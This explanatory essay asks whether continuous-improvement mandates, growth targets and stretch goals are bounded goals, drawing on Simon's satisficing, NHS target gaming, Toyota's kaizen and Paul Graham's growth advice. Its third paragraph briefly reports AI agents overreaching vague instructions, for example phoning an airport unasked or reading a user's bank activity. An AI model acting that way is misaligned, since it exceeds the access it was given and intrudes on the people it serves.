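# Continuous improvement, growth targets and stretch goals: are they goals without limits?

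## What it means to read a goal as bounded

In management and decision theory, a goal is a result that a person or organization sets out to reach. Its wording rarely specifies how much of the result is enough, which means are acceptable or how many resources to use, so whoever takes on the goal infers these from context. Someone who gives the goal a *bounded reading* aims for enough progress, by acceptable means and with a proportionate use of resources, and may then turn to other work. Someone who gives it a *maximizing reading* tries to get as much of the result as they can by any available means.

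People who state a goal usually intend the bounded reading. A few well-known business practices look like exceptions because they seem to require endless progress. Kaizen, associated with Toyota, is the practice of continually improving work in small steps from a written standard. Growth targets commit a company, often one funded by venture capital, to raising its revenue or user numbers by some rate each week, quarter or year. Stretch goals are set so high that they seem out of reach with present methods. Kaizen and growth in particular tend to be given as *mandates*, standing instructions to pursue something with no stated finishing point.

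The difference matters in practice to anyone who instructs an AI agent (a program that takes actions on a person's behalf). When an instruction doesn't say whether to act, what to act on or how far to go, the agent has to decide. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) examines this problem in software operations. An agent that interprets an instruction too broadly may phone an airport without being asked to, or read someone's bank activity to help budget a trip. Both examples of overreach come from the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026).

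### A clinic with long waits

Suppose a health board tells a clinic manager to cut waiting times. The board is the *principal*, the person or body that sets a goal for someone else to pursue. A manager who reads the goal as bounded looks for inefficiencies. Text reminders reduce missed appointments, and a nurse takes over routine checks. Once the wait has dropped from three weeks to under two, the manager turns to the vaccination campaign and the leaking roof.

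If the manager reads the goal as one to maximize, waiting times are never short enough. A two-week wait could be cut to one week, and a one-week wait to a day. The manager shortens each consultation, stops booking follow-ups because a patient with no appointment doesn't count as waiting, and eventually closes the list to new patients, since a clinic that treats nobody has no waiting times.

Parts of this happened in England, where the Department of Health began publishing star ratings for National Health Service (NHS) organizations in 2001. The ratings relied heavily on a small set of key targets, several of them about waiting times, and managers who missed them were more likely to be fired. Reported waits fell fast. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that 23% of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments in 2002, compared with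 5.3% in the spring of 2004. By March 2003, almost no patients on the waiting list in England had waited more than 12 months for a planned admission, compared with 16% in Wales, which had no star ratings.

Some of the ways of meeting the targets were bad for patients. One major hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-ups, which did not count towards the target, and 25 patients lost their vision over two years. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told Tony Blair, then prime minister, that because family doctors had a target to see patients within 48 hours, people in many places could not book an appointment more than 48 hours ahead.

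Nobody knows how common such conduct was. There was no systematic audit, and estimates of the share of organizations gaming the targets range from 7% to 33% in the studies that Bevan and Hood collected. The economist Graham Cookson later found that the targets did reduce waits but worsened other measures of quality, such as readmissions to hospital, according to *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, a summary from the Office of Health Economics.

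The four-hour target was bounded, since a hospital gained nothing on it by getting a patient through in two hours. Managers were aiming at a fixed level rather than maximizing, and the harm came from what some of them were willing to do to reach it.

### Three decision rules

We can distinguish these cases with some notation. Let *y(a)* be the result of an action *a*. For the clinic, this is the number of days the action takes off the wait. Let *A* be the *aspiration level*, the result that a person or organization counts as good enough. Let *C* be the set of actions that norms, budgets and other plans allow. *C* is normally much smaller than the set of all feasible actions.

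- **Bounded:** choose any *a* in *C* with *y(a)* ≥ *A*.
- **Constrained maximizing:** choose the *a* in *C* with the highest *y(a)*.
- **Literal maximizing:** choose the *a* with the highest *y(a)* among all feasible actions.

Say the wait is now 21 days and the board would be happy with 14, so that *A* is 7. The manager has five plans, with invented numbers:

| Plan | Days off the wait, *y(a)* | In *C*? |
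|---|---|---|
| Text reminders | 5 | Yes |
| Reminders, and a nurse for routine checks | 9 | Yes |
| Reminders, nurse, and Saturday sessions that use up the spare budget | 13 | Yes |
| All of the above, and seven-minute consultations | 16 | No (unsafe) |
| All of the above, and no follow-ups | 19 | No (unsafe) |

Literal maximizing leads the clinic to stop seeing patients a second time, while constrained maximizing leads it to run the Saturday sessions. The bounded rule allows either the nurse or the Saturday sessions. A sensible manager hires the nurse, because nine days meets the target and the money left over could repair the roof. If the board has already promised that money to the roof, the Saturday sessions were never in *C*.

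The English hospitals that gamed their targets fit none of these rules. They took any feasible action with *y(a)* ≥ *A*, which is the bounded rule without *C*, and an aspiration level alone does not protect patients. The *y* that counted towards their rating was the reported wait. In 2004/05, hospitals officially dealt with 96% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had been dealt with in that time.

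Constrained maximizing is weak in a different way, because it always takes the manager to the edge of *C* and so relies on whoever set the limits having ruled out every unacceptable action. If the board forgot to rule out seven-minute consultations, the manager will end up using them. Under the bounded rule, many actions usually qualify, so the manager can pick one that is far from any doubtful case.

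### Simon's aspiration level

Herbert Simon, an American social scientist, introduced the idea of choosing by an aspiration level in two papers published in 1955 and 1956. Economists had long assumed an "economic man" who knows the options, can rank every outcome and picks the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon saw no evidence that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity, and proposed something simpler. In his example, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Only offers above that are satisfactory, and the seller takes the first one. In modern notation, as in *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025), this is a function that equals 1 when the result exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise.

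Simon himself raised the objection that a rational seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000. One reply is that offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Another is that money above the acceptable price may matter so much less than money below it that treating every offer as either acceptable or unacceptable is a fair approximation. Both replies are consistent with more being better. The health board would also be pleased with a ten-day wait, but it hasn't asked the manager to give anything up to achieve one.

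In the same paper, Simon uses linear programming, a method of planning under fixed limits, to distinguish the bounded rule from constrained maximizing. A feasible program stays within the limits on labor, steel and so on. An optimal program is the feasible one with the highest pay-off. If the planner asks only for a pay-off above a given amount, that requirement becomes one more limit to satisfy, and the planner doesn't need to find out whether a better plan exists. This can greatly shorten the search. Simon tried a search of this kind on two chess positions and estimated that it cut roughly 10²⁴ legal sequences of moves to fewer than 100.

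In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) describes a person who forms an aspiration for how good an alternative to find, and stops searching once they find one that meets it. He called this way of choosing *satisficing*. He traces the idea to the psychologist Kurt Lewin and others, who had also noticed that aspiration levels change with experience.

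Simon argued that people satisfice because they lack the knowledge and computing power to optimize. The bounded reading of a goal rests instead on what the principal wanted. If the clinic manager had a perfect forecast of every plan, Simon's argument would lose much of its force, but the manager could still stop at two weeks because the board asked for no more. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), a paper on trial-and-error learning, likewise treats satisficing as more than a low-effort approximation to optimizing. Simon therefore supplies the form of the bounded rule, but less evidence about what people mean when they give someone else a goal.

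An economist might answer that all this is just maximizing with the costs counted. That view has some merit, and it supports the bounded reading. In the 1956 paper Simon showed that one can treat the sale of a house as an optimizing problem, and he later allowed that aspiration levels that adapt over time might, in the long run, lead to the same choices as optimizing with search costs included. Let *B(y)* be the benefit to the board of cutting the wait by *y* days, and *K(y)* the cost in money, staff time and neglected work. If benefits flatten out as *y* grows while costs steepen, then *B(y)* − *K(y)* peaks where one more day would add as much cost as benefit, that is, where *B′(y)* = *K′(y)*. That will often be well short of the largest *y* anyone could manage. A board that maximizes over everything it cares about would therefore still want a limited cut in waiting times. The maximizing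 reading is wrong because it applies "as much as possible" only to the quantity the board happened to mention.

### When the target is out of reach

It can be hard to tell from someone's conduct whether they read a goal as bounded. The NHS's 18-week standard, which dates from 2012, is an example. At the end of each month, at least 92% of the patients on a hospital's waiting list should have been waiting less than 18 weeks. The principal wrote this bound into the goal because, as *Unintended consequences of the 18-week referral to treatment standard in NHS England* (Quinn, Bird and colleagues, 2023) explains, there will always be good reasons why some patients cannot have their treatment in that time.

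Quinn and colleagues then looked at the performance of hospital trusts, the bodies that run the hospitals. In every financial year from 2015/16 to 2019/20, they found a spike in the number of trusts that had only just met the 92% target. If nobody were aiming for the target, the number of trusts at each level of performance should change smoothly around 92%. The spike is roughly what one would expect of people following a bounded rule, who work to reach *A* and ease off beyond it. It doesn't show that they stayed within *C*, because a trust could produce the same spike by treating patients who were about to breach the limit ahead of patients who needed care more.

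The spike is also a fair argument against fixed targets. A trust that has met its target has little reason to improve further on that measure, even where improving would be easy, and Bevan and Hood point out that a trust already above the target has a perverse incentive to let its performance fall back towards it. This is probably a large part of why mandates without numbers are appealing.

In 2020/21, during the pandemic, the median trust had only 64% of its patients under 18 weeks, and the evidence for a spike disappeared. Kirby (2026), in *NHS likely to fall 'a long way short' of waiting times target*, puts the current figure at around 65%, and reports a forecast by the Health Foundation, a think tank, that if recent trends continue, 92% of patients will still wait up to 35 weeks for treatment in 2029.

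A hospital at 65% has no action in *C* that gets it to *A*, at least not soon, so the bounded rule as written has no solution. In Simon's account, the aspiration level can then drop, or the search can widen to options the person had not considered, and more persistent people lean towards the wider search. Similarly, the simulated learners in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* keep exploring when the satisfaction level is too high. To an onlooker, a person who keeps searching for a way to reach a fixed but distant level looks just like a maximizer. The two behave differently only once the target is within reach, so a useful test has to be about what the holder *would* do then.

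### Four limits that a goal may lack

When people call a goal endless or unlimited, they may mean that it has no end date, no ceiling on the level sought, no limit on the effort and means that go into it, or no competing aims to draw that effort away. A goal can easily lack one of these limits and still have the others.

Keeping a garden has no end date, but the gardener need not maximize its tidiness. A gardener can have a certain level of tidiness in mind, spend a Saturday morning on the work, and go away in August.

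Breaking a record is the opposite case. It has no ceiling, because the runner would gladly keep taking seconds off the time. But the race has a finish line, the rules forbid drugs and shortcuts, and most runners don't want to ruin their knees.

A couple saving for a house may put almost no limit on their effort and save every spare dollar. But the deposit is a fixed sum, and they stop saving when they have it. In the meantime, they still pay rent and buy food.

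Competing aims are the hardest of the four to get rid of and the easiest to leave out of a goal's wording. Clearing a burning building comes close to having none, but it lasts a few minutes and has a clear limit, since it is done when everyone is out. In 1934–35 Simon studied Milwaukee's public playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department ran together. The two heads seemed to agree on the program's objectives but quarreled constantly over money. Simon recalled in his Nobel lecture that one saw a playground as a green space to maintain, and the other saw it as a place for children to play together with adult help. Neither could measure how much an extra dollar of upkeep or supervision served the shared purpose, so each pursued a nearer goal that was easier to act on. "Cut the clinic's waiting times" is also a nearer goal, set for the sake of the patients' health but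 worded without mentioning it.

### A test for real exceptions

A missing end date is weak evidence that a goal is unlimited. A stronger test is what would limit the goal's holder within a single period. If only feasibility would stop the holder from taking more of the thing, and the principal would endorse that, the goal is a real exception to the bounded reading.

The period is whatever span people plan in, such as a week, a quarter or a year. "Only feasibility" means that cost, fatigue, manners, the law and other work would not stop the holder. If the clinic manager declines to cut the wait by another day because the staff are tired, the goal was bounded, even if nobody wrote the bound down.

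The condition about the principal excludes the conduct of people who pursue a goal too zealously or cheat to meet it. The hospital that cancelled eye follow-ups went further than the health service could have wanted, so its conduct is evidence of the pressure on its managers, not of what the goal required. The principal's approval must also be informed, so ministers who were pleased with the figures for new appointments had not thereby approved of patients going blind.

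Taken strictly, this test is very hard to pass, since hardly any principal would endorse fraud to gain one more unit. Even the record-breaking runner fails it, because the rules against drugs forbid a feasible step. Constrained maximizing comes close to passing. Within *C*, its holder takes every available unit, and whether the constraints make the goal bounded depends on the larger plan it serves. The strongest evidence comes from weeks when a team has hit its number by Wednesday with money left in the budget. If its members can then turn to something else without complaint from the principal, the mandate is bounded within the week, even if its wording sets no limit.

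## Kaizen: improvement with no end date

Kaizen is the Japanese word for improvement. Toyota developed it as a factory practice in the decades after the Second World War, and many Western manufacturers took it up in the 1980s, along with a related set of methods called total quality management (TQM).

Kaizen as a mandate has no end date and no upper limit on quality or efficiency. It could still be limited within a shift or a year, depending on what would stop a team from doing more.

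### One turn of the cycle

Suppose a worker on a car assembly line fits the wiring in the doors. The team first writes down its current method, including the order of the steps, the time for each, and the parts that should be within reach. This is the standard, the best method anyone on the team knows so far. Each day the team leader compares the work with the standard. If the standard allows 58 seconds and every tenth door takes 64, something is wrong. The worker may find that one kind of clip keeps sticking in its box.

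The team then tries a change, perhaps a shallower box, and checks whether the slow doors have disappeared and whether anything has got worse, such as the number of loose clips. If the change works, the team rewrites the standard and every shift follows the new version; otherwise, the old standard stays. Either way, the team goes back to comparing the work with the sheet. Manufacturers call this loop plan-do-check-act, or PDCA.

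In *Standardized Work for Kaizen*, Richardson (2014) recalls learning the cycle as one of the first people Toyota hired at its Kentucky plant. The standard there was a car every 60 seconds. The teams had been far from it two months earlier and were surprised to reach it after several rounds of changes. They then had to keep using a new method for two or three months, measuring it daily, before improving it. A team that changed its method every day would never find out which changes had worked, so the cycle limits how fast anyone can improve.

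Taiichi Ohno, the Toyota engineer who did most to build its production system, said that there can be no kaizen without a standard. If three shifts fit the wiring in three different ways, nobody can tell whether a good week came from a change in the process or from the people who happened to be working. Improvements are also lost when nobody writes them down. An MIT student who spent six months on the assembly line of an American engine plant in 2004 concluded that improvements deteriorate without standardization (Stover, 2005, *Enabling Waste Elimination, Learning, and Continuous Improvement through Standardization*). The conclusion is plausible, though it comes from one observer at one plant.

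Shook (2018), in *Standardized Work or Kaizen?*, argues the converse of Ohno's remark, that nobody can maintain a standard without kaizen, because a process that isn't getting better is getting worse. Machines wear, staff leave and new models arrive. Some of the effort called improvement therefore only keeps the work where it was.

In an April 1992 booklet for outsiders, Toyota called standardized work and kaizen "two sides of the same coin" (reproduced in Lean Blog's *Toyota's 1992 View*). The team that follows a procedure also sets and revises it to improve efficiency, quality and working conditions. These aims can conflict. A 50-second method that strains the worker's wrist is more efficient than a 58-second one but still fails as kaizen. The mandate therefore includes the kind of competing aims that "cut the clinic's waiting times" left out.

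The booklet, as quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota Said About Their Own Production System in 1992* (2026), also reports that Toyota's employees in Japan proposed nearly two million improvements in 1990 and carried out 97% of them. Such a high rate suggests that most proposals were small and cheap, more like the shallower box than a new robot.

### Takt time and the 451st car

The clearest limit on a shift comes from the customers. *Takt time* is the working time available divided by the number of cars that customers want:

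takt time = available time ÷ demand

A seven-and-a-half-hour shift has 27,000 seconds. If dealers have ordered 450 cars for that shift, takt time is 27,000 ÷ 450 = 60 seconds, and the line should turn out one car a minute. In a study guide to a later edition of Toyota's booklet, the accounting professor James R. Martin writes that the assembly plants build only in response to dealers' orders. Output beyond demand counts as waste, because unsold cars and parts tie up money, take up space and may go out of date.

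Suppose the door team cuts its job from 58 seconds to 50. The line still moves once a minute, and demand is still 450 cars per shift. The team saves 8 × 450 = 3,600 seconds, or one hour of labor per shift.

An hour saved in eight-second pieces is not much use, so the team leader divides the work up again. For example, eight neighboring jobs of 58 seconds each take 464 seconds per car. At a takt time of 60 seconds, they need 464 ÷ 60 = 7.7 people, which in practice means eight. If the teams cut every job to 50 seconds, the total falls to 400 seconds. Seven people can then do the work at about 57 seconds each, and the eighth can move to other work.

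Takt time changes with orders. At 500 cars a shift it would be 54 seconds, so the new jobs would fit but the old 58-second ones would not. At 400 cars it would be 67.5 seconds, and each worker would take on more tasks. According to Lean Blog's second extract from the booklet, a team given a new takt time first looks for savings in its own procedures and changes the equipment only if those are not enough. Martin notes that changing equipment is harder and more expensive.

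Staff can also use takt time to work out when they will finish for the day. Byrne (2017), in *Ask Art*, describes a visit to a Toyota warehouse where a large sign read 5:28, the time the staff would finish that afternoon. They had to pick and ship all of the day's orders before they left, and they could calculate the finishing time because they knew how long each pick took. On heavy days, office staff helped. If the goal had been to ship as many parts as possible, the staff would have had no sensible way to set a finishing time.

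### Overburden and the cost plan

Takt time caps the number of cars, but it doesn't stop a manager from trying to use ever less labor on each one. The manager might assign six people instead of seven to those 400 seconds of work. Each would then have about 67 seconds of work on a line that moves every 60 seconds, so they would have to rush or skip steps.

Toyota calls this *muri*, or overburden, and treats it as a fault in the system, alongside waste (*muda*) and unevenness (*mura*). Using six people would improve the labor-per-car figure but would be a mistake by Toyota's own principles. Martin similarly describes the aim as a steady, optimal load for each worker and machine, with safety and quality considered along with quantity and cost.

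Workers can also stop the line by pulling a cord when they see something wrong. The line keeps moving until it reaches the next fixed position, which gives the team leader a little time to fix the problem before everything stops. Managers who wanted to produce as many cars as possible by any means would be very reluctant to give every worker that cord.

*Kaizen costing*, which the Japanese accounting scholar Yasuhiro Monden described in the 1990s, applies the same approach to costs. Each year, managers compare the company's planned profit with the profit it expects at current costs. They turn part of the difference into a cost-reduction target and divide that target among plants and departments. Suppose a plant spends $8,000 per car on costs it can control and expects to build 100,000 cars, for a total of $800 million. If the company's expected profit is $24 million below plan and the plant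 has to make up all of it, its target is a 3% cut, or $240 per car.

A plant that saves the $24 million by October has met its target for the year. Next year's plan starts from the lower cost and includes a new target. The size of that target depends on how much the company wants to earn, and the company doesn't ask the plant to find the lowest possible cost of making a car.

### Why each gain is half the last

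In 1984 Arthur Schneiderman, an American quality consultant, was flying home from Japan with data on one team's efforts to reduce soldering defects on circuit boards at Yokogawa-Hewlett-Packard, a maker of electronic equipment. Over five years the team had gone from about two defects on every board to only one board in 600 needing rework. Schneiderman plotted the whole record on a logarithmic scale. He recalls in *Origin of Schneiderman's Half-life Method* that the first three years of data lay on a very straight line, with the defect rate halving every 3.6 months.

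If *D₀* is the starting level of defects and *h* is the half-life, the level after time *t* is

D(t) = D₀ × 2^(−t/h)

With a half-life of nine months and 1,000 defects per million to begin with, the figures are:

| Months | Defects per million | Removed in the past nine months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – |
| 9 | 500 | 500 |
| 18 | 250 | 250 |
| 27 | 125 | 125 |
| 36 | 62.5 | 62.5 |

The formula never reaches zero, so the team could go on forever. But each halving removes half as many defects as the one before and still takes the team nine months. Suppose that removing one defect per million is worth $1,000 to the company and that nine months of the team's time costs $100,000. The first halving is worth $500,000. The fourth is worth $62,500, less than the team costs, so a company that counts its costs would move the team to another process after the third.

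This assumes that every defect matters equally. A customer might drop a supplier over the last few failures, in which case the late halvings could be worth more than the early ones. When Schneiderman last visited Yokogawa-Hewlett-Packard, the company was counting defects per billion.

*Unanticipated Side Effects of Successful Quality Programs* (Sterman, Repenning and Kofman, 1994) explains the constant rate. A team ranks the causes of defects, removes the most important one, and starts again. If it removes a fraction *I* of the remaining defects per cycle and completes *L* cycles a month, defects fall at a fractional rate φ = *I* × *L*, and the half-life is 0.693 ÷ φ. A nine-month half-life means removing about 14% of the remaining defects every two months. Defects from a single machine can halve in a few months because experiments on it are quick. Product development takes years to improve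 by the same proportion because many departments have to agree and results are slow to appear. At Yokogawa-Hewlett-Packard, the half-life rose to about eight months once most of the remaining causes lay in the boards' design, which the manufacturing team did not control.

Sterman and colleagues also allow for backsliding, which changes the long-run picture. New staff, products and equipment undo some of the earlier gains, so defects drift back towards their old level at some rate η. Leaving aside any minimum level of defects, and with *C* as the share of the workforce committed to the program, progress stops where the monthly gains equal the monthly losses:

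D = D₀ × η ÷ (φC + η)

If 1% of the eliminated defects return each month and everyone is committed, a defect rate with the nine-month half-life in the table levels off at about 115 per million. If only half the workforce is committed, it levels off at about 206. At either plateau, the team is working as hard as ever just to keep the rate from rising, as Shook would expect.

Half-lives can also be used to set targets. Ray Stata, who founded the American chip maker Analog Devices, began a quality program there in 1983. In Stata (1989), *Organizational Learning*, he admits that three years later the company still had no idea what rate of improvement would be satisfactory. It then used half-lives of nine to twelve months to set five-year goals, which meant cutting defects by a factor of between about 30 and 100. His managers at first thought this unrealistic, but they now had an aspiration level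 for each year and could tell when a division had reached it.

Schneiderman built the formula from nearly 100 examples of exemplary improvement work, which would not have included a team that gave up after six months. The formula therefore describes programs that went well and may be less reliable for others.

### What happened at Analog Devices

Analog hired Schneiderman to run its program. Sterman and colleagues report that by July 1990, defects in shipped products had fallen from 500 to 50 per million, which implies a half-life of about a year. On-time delivery had risen from 70% to 96%. Yield, the share of chips that worked, had risen from 26% to 51%, and the time to make a chip had fallen from 15 weeks to eight.

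But the company's finances worsened. Operating income fell from $46.6 million in 1985 to $6.2 million in 1990. The share price dropped from $24 in July 1987 to about $6 in November 1990, a worse performance than the rest of the semiconductor industry's in the same recession.

To find out why, Sterman and colleagues interviewed staff, went through company records and built a simulation of the whole firm, from the factory floor to the stock market. Higher yield and faster production had roughly doubled the factories' capacity, but customers didn't want twice as many chips. New products might have created the demand, but product development had barely sped up, partly because many engineers had no time for TQM. Analog also set its prices by adding a standard percentage to production costs. From 1985 to 1989 those costs fell by about 16% per unit, and prices fell with them. Indirect costs, such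 as research and sales, fell by only 9%, and operating income per unit dropped by 45%.

In 1990 Analog cut its workforce by nearly 12%, its first layoffs, and moved about 150 manufacturing jobs to the Philippines and Taiwan. Some of those laid off had worked hard on the quality program. The number of improvement teams had been growing steadily until then, but afterwards the program stalled. Schneiderman thought this was because employees were reluctant to make improvements that might eliminate their own jobs. By July 1992 on-time delivery had fallen back to 89%. Hewlett-Packard had ranked Analog first among its suppliers in 1989, and later put it second on a list of the ten worst.

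Analog was probably better off with the program than without it. When Sterman and colleagues ran the simulation without the program, revenue by the beginning of 1991 was more than 80% lower, because competitors improved and Analog did not. The size of that gap depends on how fast they assumed competitors would adopt TQM, but it is believable that revenue would have been lower. The real Analog also recovered. By May 1993 its shares were back at about $20, and it had begun a second round of quality work with more attention to product development.

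Analog had done the equivalent of cutting each assembly-line task from 58 seconds to 50 without finding new orders or other work for the people it freed. The company needed manufacturing to improve in step with demand and new products. Its workers would improve the process only as long as doing so didn't threaten their jobs. The half-life targets didn't include either of these limits.

Schneiderman's *Are There Limits to Total Quality Management?*, published in strategy+business, describes how he proposed that each of the 21 senior executives apply TQM to their own most critical problem when progress began to level off after nearly four years. Nearly all of them refused, and one said there was no time to waste on something that would not work. Schneiderman came to think they had a point, because the standard tools suit problems that a small team can take apart piece by piece, and many of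 top management's problems aren't like that.

### What the field experiments found

Analog is a single company, and its program coincided with a recession. Experiments are better at isolating the effect of management methods. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in India in which economists gave free management consulting to randomly chosen textile plants and compared them with a control group. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year, through better quality and efficiency and smaller inventories, and within three years the treated firms had opened more plants. The study covered management practices in general, not kaizen by name, but much of the benefit came from the same sources as kaizen's.

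Some of the economists went back nine years after the experiment. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) reports that the original plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. They were still well ahead of the control plants, and many practices had spread to other plants in the same firms. The two most common explanations for the lapses were that managers had left and that directors didn't have enough time. So the firms kept a good part of the gain but did not keep improving to the limit of what was feasible, and their directors attended to other things, perhaps including the new plants.

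*Sustained impacts of Kaizen training* (Higuchi, Nam and Sonobe, 2015) reports a randomized trial of short kaizen courses for small manufacturers in two places in Vietnam. The training still had a significant effect on management skills two years later. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, which summarizes such research, a 40-hour classroom course that included kaizen did not raise sales or value added by itself. Firms that also had consultants visit their workshops did seem to gain, though the gains could take two years to show. The visits also helped owners decide which practices to keep and which to abandon, so dropping a practice can be a reasonable decision about where to put effort.

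Recent evidence is thin. The largest new trial is in South Africa. *Kaizen management and corporate cohesion* (Higuchi, 2022) set out a plan to study 132 suppliers to the car industry. A computer was to assign 33 firms to one form of training, 66 to another and 33 to none. Besides performance, the researchers wanted to know whether kaizen improves relations inside firms in a formerly segregated country. In May 2026 they updated the registry entry to say that they had carried out the trial, but they had not posted any results (AEA RCT Registry, 2026). Naoki Kuriyama, a Japanese business scholar, thinks that companies that adopt kaizen superficially may see a sudden gain in productivity that fades with time (Kuriyama, 2025). This opinion fits the older findings.

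### "No limit to the up"

Many lean practitioners, the managers and consultants who teach Toyota's methods, would object to the idea of limits. Byrne, who used to run the American manufacturer Wiremold, says improvement has no upper limit. Every process contains waste, and removing some of it makes the rest easier to see. In his experience, a good company needs about four years of aggressive work before it realizes what a mess it is in. When he was an executive at Danaher, an industrial group, he took the heads of its 13 companies to Japan, where one factory held just under a day's inventory, while each Danaher company held at least 73 days' worth.

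Richardson goes further, writing that a Toyota team that couldn't see a problem in its process had to create one, for example by setting a harder standard. This is a difficulty for the bounded reading, because a team that meets its standard for a few months has to raise it, unlike a clinic manager who gets the wait down to two weeks and can leave it there.

I don't think this makes kaizen a maximizing goal, though, and Byrne's own stories are the best evidence against it.

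The warehouse staff went home at 5:28. Danaher's company heads spent three days on a factory floor every six weeks, about a tenth of their working days, and spent the rest running their companies. Byrne is right that there will always be more waste to find, even after many years, but his program limited the time spent looking for it in any six weeks.

### Management by stress

Labor critics agree that the system never lets up, and object to it for that reason. The American labor writers Mike Parker and Jane Slaughter called it "management by stress" in their 1988 book *Choosing Sides*. In their account, managers keep removing slack, such as spare parts, workers and seconds, until some part of the system fails. Lamps above the line show which stations are having trouble. If no lamp ever comes on, managers conclude that the line has too many resources and speed it up or remove a worker.

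The door team, for example, cut eight seconds from every job. Before the improvement, each member was busy for 58 seconds out of 60. The team leader then divided the work again among the seven who remained, and each was busy for 57 seconds, a gain of only one second of rest.

Toyota partly conceded this in the 1992 booklet. In a passage headed "Stimulating or Stressful?", which Lean Blog's first article quotes, Toyota acknowledged that employees can't coast and that kaizen demands "unflagging efforts" to find better methods. It added that responsibility is motivating and that nothing demoralizes people more than unproductive work.

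The best-known reply to the critics comes from NUMMI, a joint venture that Toyota and General Motors (GM) opened in 1984 in a former GM plant in Fremont, California. Most of the workers had worked there under GM. Shook, who worked for Toyota at the time, recalls that GM's engineers had designed the jobs and the workers had quietly found ways around the bad designs. Early on at NUMMI, he saw a fierce argument about continuous improvement in which a worker favored it and an engineer didn't want to fix anything that wasn't broken, which surprised a Japanese manager.

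Paul Adler, an American management scholar, studied the plant and published his reply in 1993 as *Time-and-Motion Regained*. He agreed that the work was repetitive and intense. But NUMMI's workers timed one another and wrote their own standards, whereas GM had sent in engineers with stopwatches. The company had also committed to avoiding layoffs, so nobody had to fear improving themselves out of a job, as people later did at Analog. Absenteeism was far lower than under GM, and most workers said they were satisfied.

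Adler's evidence counters the claim that workers experienced the system mainly as coercion, but it is weaker on whether the limit on overburden always held. In 1993 California's safety regulator cited NUMMI for paying too little attention to ergonomics when it introduced a new model. Adler later studied the episode with two colleagues and found that the plant did much better with its next model. In at least this case, the principle against overburden evidently needed someone who wasn't bound by the production schedule to enforce it.

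### Toyota's recalls

Toyota's growth put the system under greater strain. In 2002 the company aimed for 15% of the world car market, and in 2008 it overtook GM as the largest carmaker. In late 2009 and early 2010, it recalled millions of vehicles worldwide, mainly because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal could stick.

Akio Toyoda, a grandson of Toyota's founder, became the company's president in 2009. In February 2010 he told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Toyota might have grown too quickly. He said its traditional priorities of safety first, then quality, then volume had become confused, and the company had not been able to stop, think and make improvements as much as before.

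Toyoda, Toyota's president, testified that the pursuit of volume had left the company with less time for kaizen. He was defending the company in front of angry lawmakers, and his testimony doesn't prove that growth caused the faults, but it does fit what the cycle requires. A team needs months to test a change and establish a new standard, and it needs experienced people to teach the method to new employees. A company that is expanding quickly has less time and fewer experienced people to spare.

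## Growth targets in venture-backed companies

Toyota wanted a bigger market share alongside safe cars and a steady profit, but in a company backed by venture capital, growth can look like the only aim. Venture capital firms raise money from investors such as pension funds and university endowments, and use it to buy shares in young companies that might become very large. Their founders often state growth targets as percentages. A percentage target sets no final size for the company, because investors can always ask a company that has doubled to double again.

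Paul Graham, an American programmer and investor, wrote the best-known defense of growth targets for startups. He co-founded Y Combinator, which gives new companies some money and about three months of coaching before their founders present to investors at a Demo Day. In *Startup = Growth*, Graham (2012) defines a startup as a company designed to grow fast. A new search engine can be a startup because it can reach almost anybody who wants it, but a new barbershop isn't one because it serves people in person and few will travel far for a haircut. Many startups also use new technology or take venture capital, but Graham considers growth the only essential part.

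### Seven percent a week

Graham wants founders to know their growth rate. Some tell him they get about a hundred new customers a month, which means their rate is falling, because a hundred is a smaller share of a larger total each month. Y Combinator measures growth weekly, using revenue or, for startups that don't charge yet, active users. Graham calls 5–7% a week good and 10% exceptional, and thinks a startup that manages only 1% probably hasn't worked out what it's doing.

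He advises founders to pick a growth rate they think they can hit and just try to hit it every week. This gives them a *period target*, the level or amount of progress that a goal requires within one week, quarter or year. Founders with 1,000 users and a 7% target need 70 new users this week and 75 the next. If they get the 70, he says, they have succeeded for the week and "there's nothing more they need to do," but if they fall short, they have failed at the only thing that mattered.

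A team that reaches its target for the week by Wednesday has therefore done what Graham asked. In the notation of the clinic example, *A* is 70 users, and any action in *C* that brings in at least 70 meets the target. The founders also choose *A* themselves, and Graham asks only for a growth rate they think they can hit. If they chose the highest rate they could possibly reach, the target would hardly differ from an instruction to maximize.

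Founders who meet their weekly target early probably won't take Thursday and Friday off. Graham expects founders who have felt the pain of missing a target to prepare for later weeks, for example by hiring a programmer whose work will bring in users a month from now. The target limits how much growth they need this week, but a young startup has few other aims to spend the remaining time on.

The set of acceptable actions, *C*, is harder to find in the essay. Graham writes that anything that brings the needed growth is "ipso facto right", and he advises founders to use the target to decide whether to attend a conference, add a feature or court a big customer. In a footnote he rules out trickery, such as paying more for users than they will ever bring in, or counting people as active when they aren't. He reasons that founders who cheat can no longer tell how their company is doing. These exclusions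 keep the measurement accurate but don't protect customers or staff. Graham presumably took the law and ordinary decency for granted, as people who state goals usually do.

In Resolute Ventures' *Seeing Different Problems*, a venture investor objects that the rule satisfies founders too soon, because a product can grow phenomenally at first in a very small market. Founders who hit 7% every week would feel no need to ask how big the market is. Graham partly anticipated this by warning about products that spread quickly but lose users just as fast, so that growth suddenly stops once everyone likely to try them has done so. He also thinks that founders who keep changing their plan to hit the number usually end up with a better idea than they started with. The investor's objection makes sense only if hitting the weekly target lets founders stop.

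### Why the rate can't last

Weekly growth compounds quickly. The yearly multiples in this table come from Graham. The last column shows how long a startup with 100 users would take, at each rate, to pass eight billion users, roughly the number of people alive.

| Growth per week | Growth per year | Weeks from 100 users to 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7 times | 1,829 |
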